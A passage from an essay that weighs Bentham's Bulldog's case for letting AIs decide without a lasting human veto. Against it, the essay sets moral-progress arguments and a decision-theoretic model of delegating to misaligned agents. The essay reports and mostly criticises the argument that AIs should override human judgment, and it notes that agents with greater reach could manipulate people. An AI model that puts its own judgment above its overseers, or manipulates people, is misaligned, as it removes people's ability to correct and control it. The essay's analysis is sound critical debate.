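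Programming machines with more progressive values may not solve this. Kenward and Sinclair object that a few engineers would be choosing everyone's values without any democratic claim to do so. They also expect people to resent moral advice from a machine, much as people resent others who seem to occupy the moral high ground. They know of no research that tests this directly.

Bentham's Bulldog also fears locking in present values, which he compares to the ancient Egyptians forcing theirs on every later society. The philosopher Will MacAskill similarly said in a February 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin that fixing today's best guesses forever could build in errors nobody can see yet. To avoid this, Bentham's Bulldog would require AIs to keep revising their views.

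That would stop the AIs' values from freezing, but the public's might still freeze. Kenward and Sinclair describe moral progress as a series of struggles in which a minority wins over the majority through argument, example and sacrifice. If AIs made the decisions, reformers would need to persuade the AIs but not the public. Bentham's Bulldog might welcome this. He expects people to ignore moral advice they dislike, so he concludes that AIs should do more than advise.

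The argument has some force, because if a ruler had abolished slavery a century earlier, millions of people would have been free sooner, whatever the public thought. But an AI trained on the books of 1700 might well have defended slavery. It would have needed some way to notice that its sources were wrong. Humans noticed partly because enslaved people and abolitionists protested.

### How closely must the values match?

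Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, ask when it is rational for a person to delegate to an agent whose values may differ from their own. They consider how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how well its values match the person's, and its reach, meaning which decisions and options it has access to. Their answer depends on whether the person delegates one kind of decision or all decisions.

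In one of their examples, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8, with equal chances. If we treat these as dollars, she does best on her own by always opening it, which earns her $2 on average. Bob can find out one amount that isn't in the box. If he shared Alice's values, letting him decide would raise her average to about $2.33. But half the time he acts as if opening the box were worth $4 more than it is to her, and the other half as if it were worth $3 less. Her average with Bob is then about $1.92, so she should decide for herself.

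If both of Bob's biases shrink to 50 cents, he makes exactly the same choices about this box as a perfectly aligned Bob, and Alice gets the full benefit of his information. His values are still slightly wrong, though, and if opening a box brought a net gain of only 20 cents, he would leave it closed on some days.

Universal delegation means being willing to let the agent decide any problem at all, including the boxes where a small bias matters. Even when the two share the same values, this requires what Herrmann and colleagues call total trust:

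E_π[X | E(X) ≥ t] ≥ t

Here X is any quantity, E(X) is what the agent expects it to be, and E_π is what the person delegating expects. Whenever she learns that the agent expects X to be at least t, she must also expect X to be at least t. If their values may differ, she must also rank actions as the agent does once she learns what it believes and wants. Otherwise the agent could face a choice between two actions and take the one she thinks worse. An AI that didn't care about wild birds might decide bail well but would be a bad choice for deciding which marshes to drain.

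Reach can make up for some misalignment. In another example, Alice can access three boxes, and Bob can access those three plus two better ones. If each box is equally likely to come up, she averages about $0.67 by herself and $1.90 if she delegates to Bob. She would still be better off delegating if he kept $1 each time. But greater reach can also give an agent worse options that a human wouldn't have, such as sophisticated manipulation.

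The proofs assume that both sides have coherent preferences and follow probability theory, which real people and current AIs don't. Herrmann and colleagues think delegation is even harder with opaque systems. Their result doesn't refute Bentham's Bulldog, since he can claim that AIs would make better decisions on average without claiming that they would do better on every one. To show that they would do better on average, he would need some idea of which decisions will come up and how the AIs would handle them. A county has thousands of past bail cases to draw on, but no such records exist for governing a galaxy. Herrmann and colleagues also note that trial and error becomes less useful as the stakes rise. This weakens the testing condition, because an AI that has run a company well may never have faced a choice that can't be repeated.

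### Which decisions can wait?

Bentham's Bulldog rejects a lasting human veto by comparing it to letting an amateur veto the chess champion Magnus Carlsen's moves. The comparison works where we can tell from results who decides better, as in chess. Bail decisions are another example, since human overrides have often made them worse. The comparison is less convincing for population ethics, where we have no such results to judge by.

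Speed is a better argument against a veto, but it applies to only some decisions. If an AI has seconds to stop a cyberattack, people can delegate that task alone and test the system on simulated attacks first. He himself says that the decisions with the most value at stake concern distant parts of space, which would take a very long time to reach. In *For A Deep Reflection* he argues that humanity should reflect before it spreads across the universe, and he thinks AI could make that period fairly short. Stefan Torges may be less optimistic. His *How long is the long reflection?*, which Forethought published in November 2026, is subtitled "AI can speed up learning, but it cannot speed up becoming." If people sometimes have to live with a new idea before they can judge it, faster reasoning won't remove the wait.

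Bentham's Bulldog would answer that more time won't help if people don't care enough about morality to act on what they learn. That may be true of many people. But under his plan, the same people would have to choose which AIs to trust, decide whether those AIs had passed the tests, and agree to give up power. If their moral judgment is as poor as he thinks, they could easily hand power to the wrong AIs.
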